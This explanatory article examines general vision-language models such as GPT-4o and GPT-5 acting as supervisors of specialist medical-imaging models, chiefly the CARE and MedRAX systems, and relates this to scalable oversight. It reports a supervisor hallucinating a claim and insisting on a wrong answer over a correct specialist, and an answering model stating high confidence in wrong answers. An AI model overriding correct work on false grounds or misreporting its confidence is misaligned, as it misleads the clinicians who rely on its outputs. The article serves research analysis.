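# General vision-language models as supervisors of specialist models, compared with debate and recursive oversight

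## How a general model can supervise specialist models

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Well-known VLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are general models, which developers train on broad data without adapting them to any one field. They follow instructions in ordinary language and can reason about almost any subject. A specialist model is trained for one field or task, such as outlining organs on a scan or identifying the disease on a leaf. It accepts one kind of input and performs one task, often better than a general model does.

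Since 2023, researchers have been combining general and specialist models by putting the general model in charge. It reads the request, selects and runs the specialists, reviews their outputs and decides the final reply. A general model in this role is a supervisor, which papers also call a coordinator, director or orchestrator. The supervisor is often weaker in the field than the models it supervises, yet it may have the power to overrule them.

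### A chest X-ray question from start to finish

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a system of this kind for chest X-rays. Its supervisor is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its specialists include a classifier that scores an X-ray for 18 findings, a model that locates a described finding in the image, one that outlines organs, one that writes radiology reports, and two that answer free-form questions.

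In the paper's worked example, a user uploads an X-ray and asks the system to "ground" the main disease, meaning mark its location. The user doesn't name a disease, so GPT-4o first writes that it needs a diagnosis. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to run another model or program and receive its output. The call is a few words of JSON, a text format that software can parse, that give the classifier's name and the image file's location. The classifier returns a list of scores, of which the highest are 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

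GPT-4o takes effusion as the main disease and sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to the locating model, which returns the corners of a rectangle. Another call draws the rectangle on the X-ray, and GPT-4o replies that the image shows clear signs of pleural effusion. The user then asks for an outline of the more affected lung. GPT-4o infers from the rectangle's position that this is the right lung, calls the outlining model for that organ, and returns the result. Throughout the exchange, GPT-4o repeats a loop of observing, reasoning and acting until it can answer, needs something from the user, or runs out of time.

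GPT-4o planned the task well but checked very little. It treated the finding with the highest score as the main disease, although a classifier's score measures how likely a finding is, not how much it matters, and atelectasis scored almost as high. The reply's claim of "clear signs" is based on one score from one classifier.

### Three jobs and three kinds of authority

The supervisor's work divides into planning, calling and verifying. Planning means breaking the request into steps, matching each step to a specialist, and deciding when to call none. *LATTE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained small VLMs to leave perception (reading text, finding objects, estimating depth) to vision specialists and reason over the results. Across six benchmarks, the trained models averaged 4 to 5 points higher than the same models trained to answer directly. But on some source datasets, GPT-4o, which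 produced the training examples, was right more often without tools, and on some its tool-assisted answers were wrong far more often than right. *LATTE* treated those datasets as unsuitable for teaching tool use.

Calling a specialist model is mostly clerical work, but a general model can still make clerical errors. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) labels images "Figure 1" and "Figure 2" in its chest X-ray system because models make mistakes when they write out long file paths.

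Verification includes any check the general model makes on a specialist's result before accepting it. The model can compare the results of different specialists, compare an answer with the reasoning given for it, or look at the image again.

A system can be called an "agent" even if its supervisor does little of this. In *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI for reading tissue slides, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) check whether each system's intermediate findings change its later steps, whether its reasoning model picks the tools while the system runs, and whether it retrieves outside knowledge. One multi-agent system they examine, WSI-Agents, always runs the same stages of task allocation, verification and summary. It scored 10 to 17% above its rivals, but they differed in underlying model, training data and computing budget, so nobody can tell how much the organisation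 contributed. Most results in this area have the same problem. Showing that a supervisor caused a gain requires testing the same specialists without it.

The jobs describe what a supervisor does, but its designers decide how much authority it has to change things based on its conclusions.

The least authority a general model can have over specialist models is choosing which one to use. This choice can matter a good deal because many tasks have no single best specialist. In *Picking the Right Specialist*, Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) assembled 55 chest X-ray models, 17 of them for detecting disease, and found that different models did well on different images. Picking the right detector for each case would have brought large gains, while picking at random sometimes did worse than using a single model throughout. In their solution, the general model makes only part of the choice: a language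 model sorts the query into a task, and a small trained network then picks the specialist. The network uses a few dozen past examples of how each candidate behaved, giving most weight to those that resemble the new image.

Some supervisors can also send work back. *MedSAM3* (2025) describes an agent in which a general or medical VLM plans a series of steps and calls a specialist to outline structures in medical images. The specialist produces all the outlines. The VLM inspects them after each step and revises the plan until it judges the request satisfied or concludes that no valid outline exists.

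The strongest authority a supervisor can have is to replace the answer. It then has the final judgement and can return something no specialist proposed. A supervisor can freely combine different kinds of authority. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a coordinator for medical questions that plans the calls, can re-run a specialist and can also correct its answer.

### History

The first general models used as supervisors could not process images. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT, then a text-only model, to control models from the public repository Hugging Face. ChatGPT split a request into tasks, chose a model for each from written descriptions, received the outputs and composed a response. The repository held too many descriptions for one prompt, so the software shortlisted models of the right type by number of downloads, using popularity as a proxy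 for quality. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to 22 image models. ChatGPT received file names and text but not the images, and its instructions required it to be "loyal to the output" of the image models. In *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023), a code-writing model turned each question into a Python program that called the specialists as functions. To answer how many muffins each child can fairly have, the program finds the muffins and the children, then divides. The code-writing model received only the question, so it could not notice if a detector missed a muffin. Among later medical systems, *MMedAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained a planner on 48,000 examples to use six medical tools and write the final answer. Its planner was LLaVA-Med, a VLM already adapted to biomedicine and so partly a specialist itself. MedRAX (2025) instead used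 a general model without such adaptation that could process the X-ray directly.

### The mixed case and scalable oversight

A text-only controller could not see the image, so it had no independent grounds for doubting an image model's output, and it made sense to instruct it to accept that output. A VLM can examine the image itself and disagree with the image model, which raises the question of how far to trust its disagreement.

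Research on scalable oversight addresses the related problem of how a weaker supervisor can reliably oversee a system that is stronger than it at the task. Usually the supervisors are people and the systems are AIs whose work they can no longer judge unaided. Proposals include debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, and recursive schemes such as amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help the overseer evaluate other AI systems. A general VLM supervising specialist models only partly fits this description, because it is weaker than they are in their field but stronger in general reasoning.

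The domain gap is how much weaker the supervisor is than a specialist, measured as the specialist's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the same questions. Huai and colleagues tested their system on 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The supervisor, a small open model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), answered 52.4% correctly by itself. Its two specialists, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, scored 66.7% and 70.2%, so the gap was 14 to 18 points. GPT-4o scored 58.4% on the same questions, also below both specialists. Both general models are now old, and a current one might well close the gap.

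In some tests, a general model already outperforms specialists it supervises. On 2,500 harder questions that Fallahpour and colleagues drew from published radiology cases, GPT-4o alone scored 56.4%, while CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, the two question-answering specialists it could consult, scored 39.5% and 28.7%. MedRAX, the full system combining GPT-4o with its specialists, scored 63.1%. So on these questions, consulting the set of specialists helped, even though two of them were much weaker than GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o also wrote the questions from the case reports, which may have favoured it. Still, specialist training doesn't guarantee that a model will be better than its supervisor at a particular set of questions, so this has to be checked each time.

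### Checking consistency and checking truth

A supervisor in the mixed case is much better placed to verify that a specialist's answer follows from its reasoning than to verify that the reasoning describes the image correctly. Suppose a specialist writes that fluid has collected around the right lung and then selects the option "left". Any careful reader can see, without medical training, that the answer contradicts the reasoning. Now suppose the specialist describes fluid around the right lung and selects "right", but there is no fluid. The answer is consistent with the reasoning, so to catch the error the supervisor has to read the X-ray correctly or find evidence that does not depend on the specialist.

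A supervisor can check consistency using general reasoning, where it is strong, but checking truth requires knowledge of the field, where it may be weak. This is a good argument for restricting the supervisor to consistency, and Du and colleagues instruct their coordinator to check the specialists' logic and leave clinical judgement alone. However, a supervisor restricted in this way will miss coherent mistakes and may distrust correct answers that are clumsily reasoned.

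Checking a specialist's stated reasoning may also reveal little about whether its answer is right. Lu and colleagues point out that an explanation produced after the fact may not represent the computation that led to the prediction. Many specialists also give no explanation, such as the classifier in the effusion example, which returned only scores.

A general model can also compare specialists with one another, but their agreement is again a form of consistency, and its value depends on how independent the models are. In MedRAX, the classifier and the locating model both learned partly from the same two public X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, so they could easily share a mistake.

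When specialists disagree, the supervisor knows that at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Fallahpour and colleagues report that MedRAX sometimes struggles when its tools contradict each other. Huai and colleagues describe a case in which Lingshu gave a wrong answer with a detailed justification and MedGemma gave the right one with none. An untrained supervisor chose Lingshu's answer, probably because of the detail. One case proves little, but across all the cases where the two specialists disagreed and one was right, supervisors with no training on the specialists' reliability picked the right one only 54.0% of the time under one method and 57.5% under another, compared with 50% for random guessing.

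### When overriding pays

An override occurs when the supervisor replaces a specialist's answer with a different one. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and damage if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Overrides improve overall accuracy only if rescues outnumber cases of damage.

Let the specialist be right with probability p. Of its errors, the supervisor flags a share s, and of those flagged it corrects a share c. (The rest of the flagged errors go from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy where it was.) Of the specialist's right answers, the supervisor wrongly replaces a share f. Rescues then make up (1 − p)sc of all questions and damage makes up pf, so the net change in accuracy is

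(1 − p)sc − pf.

Overriding pays only if this is positive, that is, if

f < sc(1 − p)/p.

A supervisor with s = 0.5 and c = 0.6 flags half of all errors and corrects 60% of those it flags. If a specialist is right 60% of the time, 1,000 of its answers include 400 errors, of which the supervisor flags 200 and corrects 120. It can therefore make up to 120 of the 600 right answers wrong, or 20%, without lowering overall accuracy. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, there are only 50 errors. The supervisor flags 25 and corrects 15, so it can make at most 15 of the 950 right answers wrong, about 1.6%, without lowering overall accuracy.

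| Specialist's accuracy (p) | Most right answers the supervisor can afford to spoil (f) | Gain in accuracy if it spoils none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 12 points |
| 70% | 12.9% | 9 points |
| 80% | 7.5% | 6 points |
| 90% | 3.3% | 3 points |
| 95% | 1.6% | 1.5 points |

The more accurate the specialist, the fewer false alarms the supervisor can raise before it does more harm than good, and the less it can improve results even if it raises none. The table probably overstates the benefit of supervising good specialists, because it holds s and c fixed. The errors that a 95% accurate specialist still makes are likely to be hard for a model with less knowledge of the field to spot or correct.

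If a supervisor always replaces the specialist's answer with its own, the rule gives a net change equal to the supervisor's accuracy minus the specialist's. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B supervising Lingshu, that would be a loss of about 18 points, the size of the domain gap between them. A supervisor that is less accurate than the specialist can help only by overriding answers selectively, where it is unusually likely to be right.

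The chest X-ray results of Huai and colleagues give a rough idea of how hard it is to tell which specialist is right when two disagree. Their percentages imply that the two specialists disagreed, and one of them was right, on about 174 of the 618 questions. If both answered as they did when tested alone, Lingshu was right about 98 times and MedGemma about 76, so always believing Lingshu would have been correct in 56% of these conflicts. The untrained supervisor that scored 54.0% did slightly worse, and its system answered 69.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone.

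Huai and colleagues then trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning. When the specialists conflicted, it tried relying on one or the other and received a reward if the final answer was correct. After training, it chose correctly in 63.8% of the conflicts and raised overall accuracy to 73.8%, 3.6 points above Lingshu. The training and test questions came from different parts of the same benchmark, so it is unclear how well what the supervisor learned would transfer to another hospital's X-rays.

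Such training can teach a supervisor, among other things, that p varies between sets of questions. Lingshu scored 92.7% on one subset of the benchmark and 65.2% on another. With the values of s and c used above, a supervisor could spoil up to 16% of Lingshu's right answers on the harder subset without lowering overall accuracy, but only 2.4% on the easier one. A supervisor that overrode Lingshu equally readily on both would do so too often on the easier subset or too rarely on the harder one.

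The effect of a false alarm also depends on the supervisor's authority. If the supervisor sends the work back and the specialist repeats its right answer, the false alarm only wastes time, but a supervisor that changes the answer directly will almost always replace a right answer with a wrong one. The rule also counts every error equally, which is wrong wherever a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Each rescue and each instance of damage should then be weighted by its consequences, and a supervisor that lowers accuracy a little could still be worth having.

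Applying any of this requires knowing s, c and f, which cannot be worked out from a single accuracy figure for the whole system. Measuring them requires a record of the specialist's original answer next to every override. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasise accuracy and similar scores, while tool selection and recovery from errors get less consistent attention.

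## CARE: a general model that plans, calls tools and reviews medical answers

Du and colleagues kept a record of this kind for CARE, a system that answers questions about medical images, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They compared the specialists' answers with the final answers after GPT-5, a general model, had reviewed them, and also ran the same specialists without GPT-5. Their figures let readers count rescues and damage on four sets of test questions.

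### From the image to an answer

CARE receives a medical image and a question, such as which disease a CT scan shows. Three specialist models then run in turn. A naming model lists the structures worth looking at, an outlining model finds them in the image, and an answering model replies to the question.

The naming model is a small VLM with 2 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions that GPT-4o wrote about images with labelled organs, lesions and devices. The reward was higher the closer the model's names were in meaning to the labels, so near-synonyms earned partial reward. On test questions of the same kind, it named the right structures 85.2% of the time, while GPT-5 scored 40.5%. When GPT-5's names replaced the naming model's, the accuracy of the whole system fell from 77.5% to 72.7%. Some of GPT-5's shortfall may be due to vocabulary,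 because the labels come from a fixed list of 208 names that the naming model had learned and GPT-5 had not.

The outlining model computes, for every pixel, the probability that the pixel belongs to the named structure. The pixels it selects form a mask. CARE gives each mask a confidence score,

C = 1 − H / log 2,

where H is the entropy of the pixel probabilities, a measure of how undecided they are. A single pixel with probability p has entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is zero if p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2, at p = 0.5. Averaged over the pixels, it gives a confidence of 0% if the model is undecided everywhere and 100% if it is certain everywhere. A mask whose pixels all had probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 would score 53%. With 0.95 and 0.05 it would score 71%, just above CARE's cut-off of 70%, below which the system discards the mask.

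Du and colleagues tested five cut-offs for filtering masks in the version without GPT-5. The 70% cut-off gave the highest average accuracy, 74.9%. Keeping every mask gave 74.2%, and a cut-off of 100%, which removes practically all masks, gave 72.5%. Masks filtered at 70% therefore raised accuracy by 2.4 points over using almost none, and filtering accounted for 0.7 of those points.

The filter can only remove masks that the outlining model produces with low confidence. If the model outlines the wrong lobe of a lung with high confidence, C is high and the filter keeps the mask. If C is averaged over the whole image, a small lesion can also score high despite low confidence in its own pixels, because the many background pixels are easy to classify.

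The answering model always receives the full image and a second image that shows the evidence in one of three views. The zoom-in view is a crop around the structure, for fine detail. The mask view is the black-and-white mask, which shows position and shape. The global view is a mask that covers the entire image. CARE uses it for questions about the whole image, such as what type of scan it is, and when no mask passed the cut-off. The prompt also includes the structure's name and the confidence score.

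*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to keep the full image. The researchers gave four general models only a crop around the correct region, taken from human annotations. On 589 anatomy questions, every model's accuracy on the closed ones (yes/no or one-word answers) fell, by between 0.9 and 18.0 points. They attribute the drop to lost context, such as the cues that show which side of the body is which. CARE adds the crop to the full image, and its answering model has learned to use it. Always using the crop gave 74.9% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for always using the global view.

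Du and colleagues built the answering model from InternVL3-8B, an openly available general VLM with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 medical questions, first to imitate examples and then with reinforcement learning. The reward had three parts: one for a correct final answer, one for the right format, and a smaller bonus for longer reasoning, up to a limit. The length bonus raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 74.9%, although it rewards padding as much as useful reasoning. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was true or led to the answer. The model can therefore give reasoning for one option and then select another, and GPT-5 has to catch this fault in its review.

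Without a supervisor, CARE runs as a fixed pipeline. The answering model answers once with each of three views, and the pipeline takes the majority answer. If all three answers differ, or the question is open-ended, it takes the answer from the zoom-in view.

### The supervisor's instructions

In the supervised version, GPT-5 decides which specialists to call and selects one view. It can skip the naming and outlining models when a question concerns the whole image, but it must call the answering model at least once. GPT-5 then checks whether that model's reasoning conflicts with its answer. If so, GPT-5 can call the model again or correct the answer with its own reasoning.

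This power to correct is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' instruction to check only the specialists' logic and leave clinical judgements alone. When the reasoning contradicts the answer, GPT-5 has to decide which is wrong before correcting either. If it keeps the reasoning and changes the answer, it has accepted a medical claim about the image.

Calling the answering model again only partly avoids that choice. The specialists run with their randomness set to zero, so the same input should return the same answer. To get a different answer, GPT-5 has to change the input, most naturally the evidence view, and choosing a better view also requires some idea of what the image shows.

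The arrangement works as intended in one published example, where the task is to identify a disease on a CT scan. The naming model proposes an impractical structure, GPT-5 corrects the proposal and picks a suitable view, and the answering model can then focus on the right detail. Here GPT-5 contributes before the answering model responds, and the specialist model interprets the scan.

### Accuracy with and without the supervisor

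Du and colleagues used four public test sets. They drew 3,000 closed questions from OmniMedVQA, which covers many types of medical image. VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain both closed and open-ended radiology questions. The answering model had trained on other questions from these three collections, so they are in-domain. It had not trained on the fourth set, VQA-Med-2019, which is therefore out-of-domain. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers.

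| Test set | GPT-5 alone | Fixed pipeline | Specialists supervised by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 74.7% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| VQA-RAD | 63.2% | 63.6% | 68.3% |
| SLAKE | 67.8% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| VQA-Med-2019 (out-of-domain) | 62.2% | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| Mean of the four | 67.0% | 74.9% | 77.5% |

The supervised system beats GPT-5 alone by 10.5 points and the fixed pipeline by 2.6, but only the comparison with the pipeline measures what supervision adds. Most of the improvement came before supervision was added. InternVL3-8B originally scored 65.3%. Fine-tuning it on CARE's training data raised that to 70.8%, and dividing the work among three specialists raised it to 74.9%.

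The mean weights all four test sets equally, although OmniMedVQA has more questions than the other three together. The very high scores on OmniMedVQA also raise the mean a lot. Du and colleagues split OmniMedVQA at random into training and test questions, so the two parts may contain very similar images.

On VQA-Med-2019, by contrast, fine-tuning lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 57.4% to 53.8%, and the full pipeline only brought it back to 56.6%. The specialists had improved only on the collections they trained on. GPT-5 outscored them on VQA-Med-2019, which is also one of the two sets where it helped most as a supervisor.

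### Planning and review

The supervisor both plans and reviews, so Du and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-5 planned the tool calls but did not review the answers. They report scores of 95.9% on OmniMedVQA, 65.1% on VQA-RAD, 81.3% on SLAKE and 53.4% on VQA-Med-2019, and 74.8% overall.

The mean of those four scores is 73.9%. The other rows of the same table average correctly, so one number in this row is probably a misprint. If the overall score is wrong, planning alone lowered the score by a point compared with the fixed pipeline. If the VQA-Med-2019 score should be 56.8%, the mean matches the printed overall score of 74.8%, and planning made almost no difference. The record of overrides is weak evidence for 56.8%. It implies that the answering model was right on exactly that share of VQA-Med-2019 questions before GPT-5 changed any answers, but for the other three sets it implies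 slightly higher scores than those in the planning-only row.

On either reading, planning did not raise accuracy. The supervisor's whole gain depended on review, which added 2.7 or 3.6 points to the accuracy of planning alone. Planning did reduce the number of tool calls per question, from five in the fixed pipeline to 2.5 with GPT-5.

### Rescues and damage

Du and colleagues found that, averaged over the four test sets, GPT-5 changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.84% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 3.05%, a net gain of 1.79 percentage points.

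The table below shows these figures alongside the domain gap, defined here as the fixed pipeline's accuracy minus the accuracy of GPT-5 alone. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores, assuming that the accuracy before the overrides equals the final accuracy minus the overrides' net effect.

| Test set | Domain gap | Rescues | Damage | Net | Share of errors rescued | Share of right answers spoiled |
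|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 21.4 points | 1.90% | 0.57% | +1.33 | 57% | 0.6% |
| VQA-RAD | 0.5 points | 7.09% | 4.87% | +2.22 | 21% | 7.4% |
| SLAKE | 15.5 points | 2.77% | 3.15% | −0.38 | 17% | 3.8% |
| VQA-Med-2019 | −5.6 points | 7.60% | 3.60% | +4.00 | 18% | 6.3% |

(For VQA-Med-2019, the paper prints a net gain of 4.20, but 7.60 minus 3.60 is 4.00, and only 4.00 fits the printed overall average.)

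GPT-5 corrected nearly the same share of the specialists' errors on SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. It spoiled a smaller share of the right answers on SLAKE (3.8%) than on VQA-Med-2019 (6.3%), yet it lost accuracy on SLAKE and gained four points on VQA-Med-2019. The answering model was right on about 83% of SLAKE questions, so there were few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. By the break-even rule, GPT-5 would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than 3.3% of the right answers on SLAKE or more than 13.4% on VQA-Med-2019.

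On three of the sets, the benefit of overrides depended on the domain gap. Overrides worked best where GPT-5 outscored the specialists, worked fairly well where the two were level, and did slightly more harm than good where GPT-5 was 15 points behind. OmniMedVQA was the exception, because GPT-5 was 21 points behind there but still corrected more than half of the few remaining errors and made almost no correct answers wrong. One likely reason is that OmniMedVQA has only closed questions, on which an answer that contradicts its own reasoning is easy to spot. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't sort the overrides by cause.

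Some of these differences rest on few questions. The SLAKE loss comes from about 29 rescues and 33 cases of damage, which is no real difference. VQA-RAD had about 32 rescues and 22 cases of damage, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven roughly one time in five. VQA-Med-2019 had 38 rescues and 18 cases of damage, if its test set has 500 questions, as its scores suggest. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in a hundred. Grading adds more noise. When Du and colleagues had four models grade the supervised system's answers, its SLAKE score ranged from 82.4% to 84.4%.

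Overrides produced a net gain of 1.8 points, which is also smaller than the 2.7 or 3.6 points gained by adding review to planning. Repeated calls to the answering model may explain the difference, if an answer that changed after a second call did not count as an override. Variation between runs could also explain it, because OpenAI's interface did not let Du and colleagues control GPT-5's randomness.

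### Whether GPT-5 provides the final answer

Du and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a verifier and planner, "not a final answer provider". Their evidence is that the supervised system scored 83.1% on the three in-domain sets, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone, so GPT-5's own medical knowledge cannot account for most of the right answers.

That argument is sound for the in-domain sets, and the override record strengthens it. GPT-5 alone got a quarter of the OmniMedVQA questions wrong. If it had been replacing the specialists' answers with its own, it would have turned far more than 0.6% of their correct answers into wrong ones.

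But GPT-5 makes the final judgement, and it sometimes overrides an answer. Rescues and damage together made up 12.0% of questions on VQA-RAD and 11.2% on VQA-Med-2019. These figures exclude cases where GPT-5 replaced one wrong answer with another, so the true rate of overriding is probably higher. When GPT-5 overrode an answer, it either supplied its own or chose between answers from repeated calls.

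The out-of-domain results fit the claim least well. Du and colleagues built a smaller CARE with a 2-billion-parameter answering model. Without supervision, it scored 53.6% on VQA-Med-2019, three points below the larger version. With GPT-5 supervising, the two versions scored 60.6% and 60.8%. Using a much weaker answering model barely changed the supervised result, so the supervisor must be supplying many of the correct answers. On SLAKE, the difference between the two versions persisted under supervision (77.2% against 83.1%), as one would expect where the specialists supply most of the correct answers.

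GPT-5 alone scored 62.2% on VQA-Med-2019, higher than the 60.8% it reached with the specialists' help. That difference is only about seven questions, too few to conclude that the specialists did harm, but the more complex system didn't improve on GPT-5 alone here. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 61.6% alone. Replacing every specialist answer with GPT-5's own would have gained 5.6 points over the fixed pipeline, while having GPT-5 review those answers gained 4.2.

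This looks like misplaced deference, and the instructions encourage it. GPT-5 had to consult the answering model and was instructed not to make clinical judgements, even though its own were better on these questions. However, VQA-Med-2019 had been public for years and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training data, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the questions before.

The opposite error also occurs. In one failure that Du and colleagues publish, the specialist answering model correctly answers a question about a CT image. GPT-5 has introduced a false claim earlier in the exchange, carries it through the later steps, and insists on a wrong answer based on it. Du and colleagues call this a common type of failure and list hallucination, "especially from the coordinator", among the system's limitations.

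### Deferring to a confident specialist

To address such cases, Du and colleagues tried stopping the supervisor from overruling a specialist that is sure of its answer. They asked the answering model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The system kept that model's answer if the rating reached a set threshold, and otherwise used GPT-5's final answer.

| Threshold for keeping the specialist's answer | OmniMedVQA | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | VQA-Med-2019 | Mean |
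|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96.7% | 66.3% | 83.8% | 56.4% | 75.8% |
| 50 | 96.7% | 67.4% | 83.9% | 56.6% | 76.2% |
| 75 | 97.5% | 67.9% | 83.7% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 always decides | 98.0% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 60.8% | 77.5% |

The rule raised the score on SLAKE by 0.6 to 0.8 points at every threshold, as one would hope, since overrides had done slightly more harm than good there. On VQA-Med-2019 it lowered the score by at least four points. Even with a threshold of 75, the system scored 56.8%, almost the same as with no supervisor.

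So on unfamiliar questions, the answering model must have claimed high confidence in most of the wrong answers that GPT-5 had been correcting. The simpler explanation for the out-of-domain loss is that the model's stated confidence was unreliable where it lacked training, and nothing in its reward taught it to report confidence accurately. Du and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that the rule adds nothing because GPT-5 already considers how confident the answering model's reasoning is when reviewing it.

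### Other supervisors

GPT-5 was the only untrained general model that improved on the fixed pipeline. The system scored 73.3% with GPT-4o as supervisor and 74.0% with InternVL3-38B, a larger relative of the answering model. A majority vote among the three views scored higher, at 74.9%. Du and colleagues report that GPT-4o tended to edit too many answers and that weaker supervisors sometimes chose the wrong view or hallucinated. They left out the smaller untrained InternVL3 models because these could not make correct tool calls.

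GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-5 on these medical questions when working alone (61.4% against 67.0%), so it may have failed as a supervisor because it knew less. That cannot explain the failure of InternVL3-38B, which scored 67.3% alone, slightly more than GPT-5, yet as a supervisor took accuracy 0.9 points below the majority vote while GPT-5 took it 2.6 points above. GPT-5 was presumably better at the skills of supervision, such as following a long argument and leaving a sound answer alone. InternVL3-38B also comes from the same model family as the specialist it was checking and may share some of its blind spots. The paper does not report how many answers either of the weaker supervisors rescued or damaged, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

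Du and colleagues also trained a supervisor of their own from InternVL3-8B, by reinforcement learning. For each training question, they first recorded which of the three evidence views led the answering model to a correct answer. Call this set of views V. The supervisor then chose a view c, and its reward was

R(c) = 1 if c is in V, and 0 otherwise,

plus small terms for correct formatting and for not repeating itself. If the zoom-in and mask views both led to the right answer, either choice earned the full reward.

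This reward trains the supervisor only to choose evidence. The supervisor learns nothing from questions where all three views work or none does, because every choice then earns the same reward. Such questions are probably common, since the training questions come from the same collections the answering model had trained on.

The trained supervisor, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 75.1%, only 0.2 points above the majority vote. It was slightly worse in-domain (80.7% against 81.0%) and better out-of-domain (58.2% against 56.6%). It only picks the view and cannot review answers, so unlike GPT-5 it can neither correct a wrong answer nor change a right one to a wrong one. It scored higher than two larger general models that could also change the answer.

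### Running time and human ratings

GPT-5's supervision is slow. On OmniMedVQA, a question took 43.5 seconds with GPT-5 and 7.2 seconds with the fixed pipeline, even though GPT-5 made half as many tool calls. GPT-5 itself took 39.3 of the 43.5 seconds. The supervised system was 1.8 points more accurate, so each additional right answer took about 34 minutes of extra processing. The trained 8B supervisor needed 6.2 seconds per question. If the pipeline always uses the zoom-in view, it takes about 3.4 seconds and scores the same 74.9% as the majority vote.

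Du and colleagues argue for the design partly because it is accountable, meaning that a reader can follow how the system reached its answer. To test this, they randomly chose 35 questions the system had answered correctly. Nine people who held or were studying for a medical degree or a doctorate judged whether the reasoning was sound. The pass rate was 82.1% with GPT-5 as supervisor and 73.9% with GPT-4o.

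Thirty-five cases is a small sample, and Du and colleagues say they still need to involve experts with clinical experience. A bigger weakness is that the sample includes only correct answers. Doctors need the reasoning most when the answer is wrong, because a visible flaw might reveal the error. This sample cannot show whether the reasoning behind wrong answers has visible flaws or looks just as convincing. Even for these correct answers, the reasoning was rejected in about 18% of judgements, although GPT-5 had already reviewed it. Du and colleagues restrict CARE to research and rule out its use for diagnosis.

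### Newer general models

Chen and colleagues tested some general models newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on two of the same collections. On closed questions, GPT-5.1 scored 58.1% on SLAKE and 67.6% on VQA-RAD, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on SLAKE and 79.4% on VQA-RAD. CARE with GPT-5 as supervisor scored 89.2% on SLAKE's closed questions and 78.9% on VQA-RAD's. The comparison is rough because the graders differed, but GPT-5.5 alone appears to match CARE on VQA-RAD and fall well behind it on SLAKE.

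Even for GPT-5, the measured domain gap depends on who measures it and how. Du and colleagues report 63.2% on VQA-RAD, including open-ended questions. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, used only the 251 yes/no questions and report 70.9% for GPT-5 and 74.9% for GPT-5-mini. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports the same two figures with the models reversed. Differences this large could turn CARE's half-point gap on VQA-RAD into a clear lead for either side. The domain gap is clearer in other fields, such as mammogram reading, where Florea and colleagues found GPT-5 right 52 to 64% of the time, while specialised systems exceed 80%.

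Newer models have improved much less at locating things in medical images, which a supervisor would need to do to check a mask. Chen and colleagues gave models 418 requests, based on SLAKE images, to draw a box around a named organ. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the general models, at 0.24. Placing a box in the middle of every image scored 0.10, and two medical VLMs, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored lower than that.

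CARE's own results suggest that GPT-5 does not make up for bad masks either. When Du and colleagues replaced their outlining model with BiomedParse, a general-purpose medical model that was much less accurate in their tests, the supervised system's score fell from 77.5% to 74.1%. That was lower than the fixed pipeline's score with good masks, even though GPT-5 was still planning and reviewing.

Training can teach a model to locate organs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter general model on medical answers mixed with a small number of correct bounding boxes, and its overlap score rose from 0.11 to 0.39. When they fine-tuned the same model on answers alone, it became much better at answering SLAKE questions but no longer produced a usable box in any of 418 attempts. CARE avoids that loss by using a separate model for outlining.

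## Plant disease diagnosis: a general model choosing between two classifiers

CARE has a single answering model, so when GPT-5 doubted an answer, it had no second specialist's answer to consider. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two specialists diagnose the same plant and a general model makes the final diagnosis. The general model can choose either specialist's diagnosis or reject both and give its own. Its own diagnoses were so rarely right that Sapkota and colleagues advise against allowing them.

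### Two classifiers and a small supervisor

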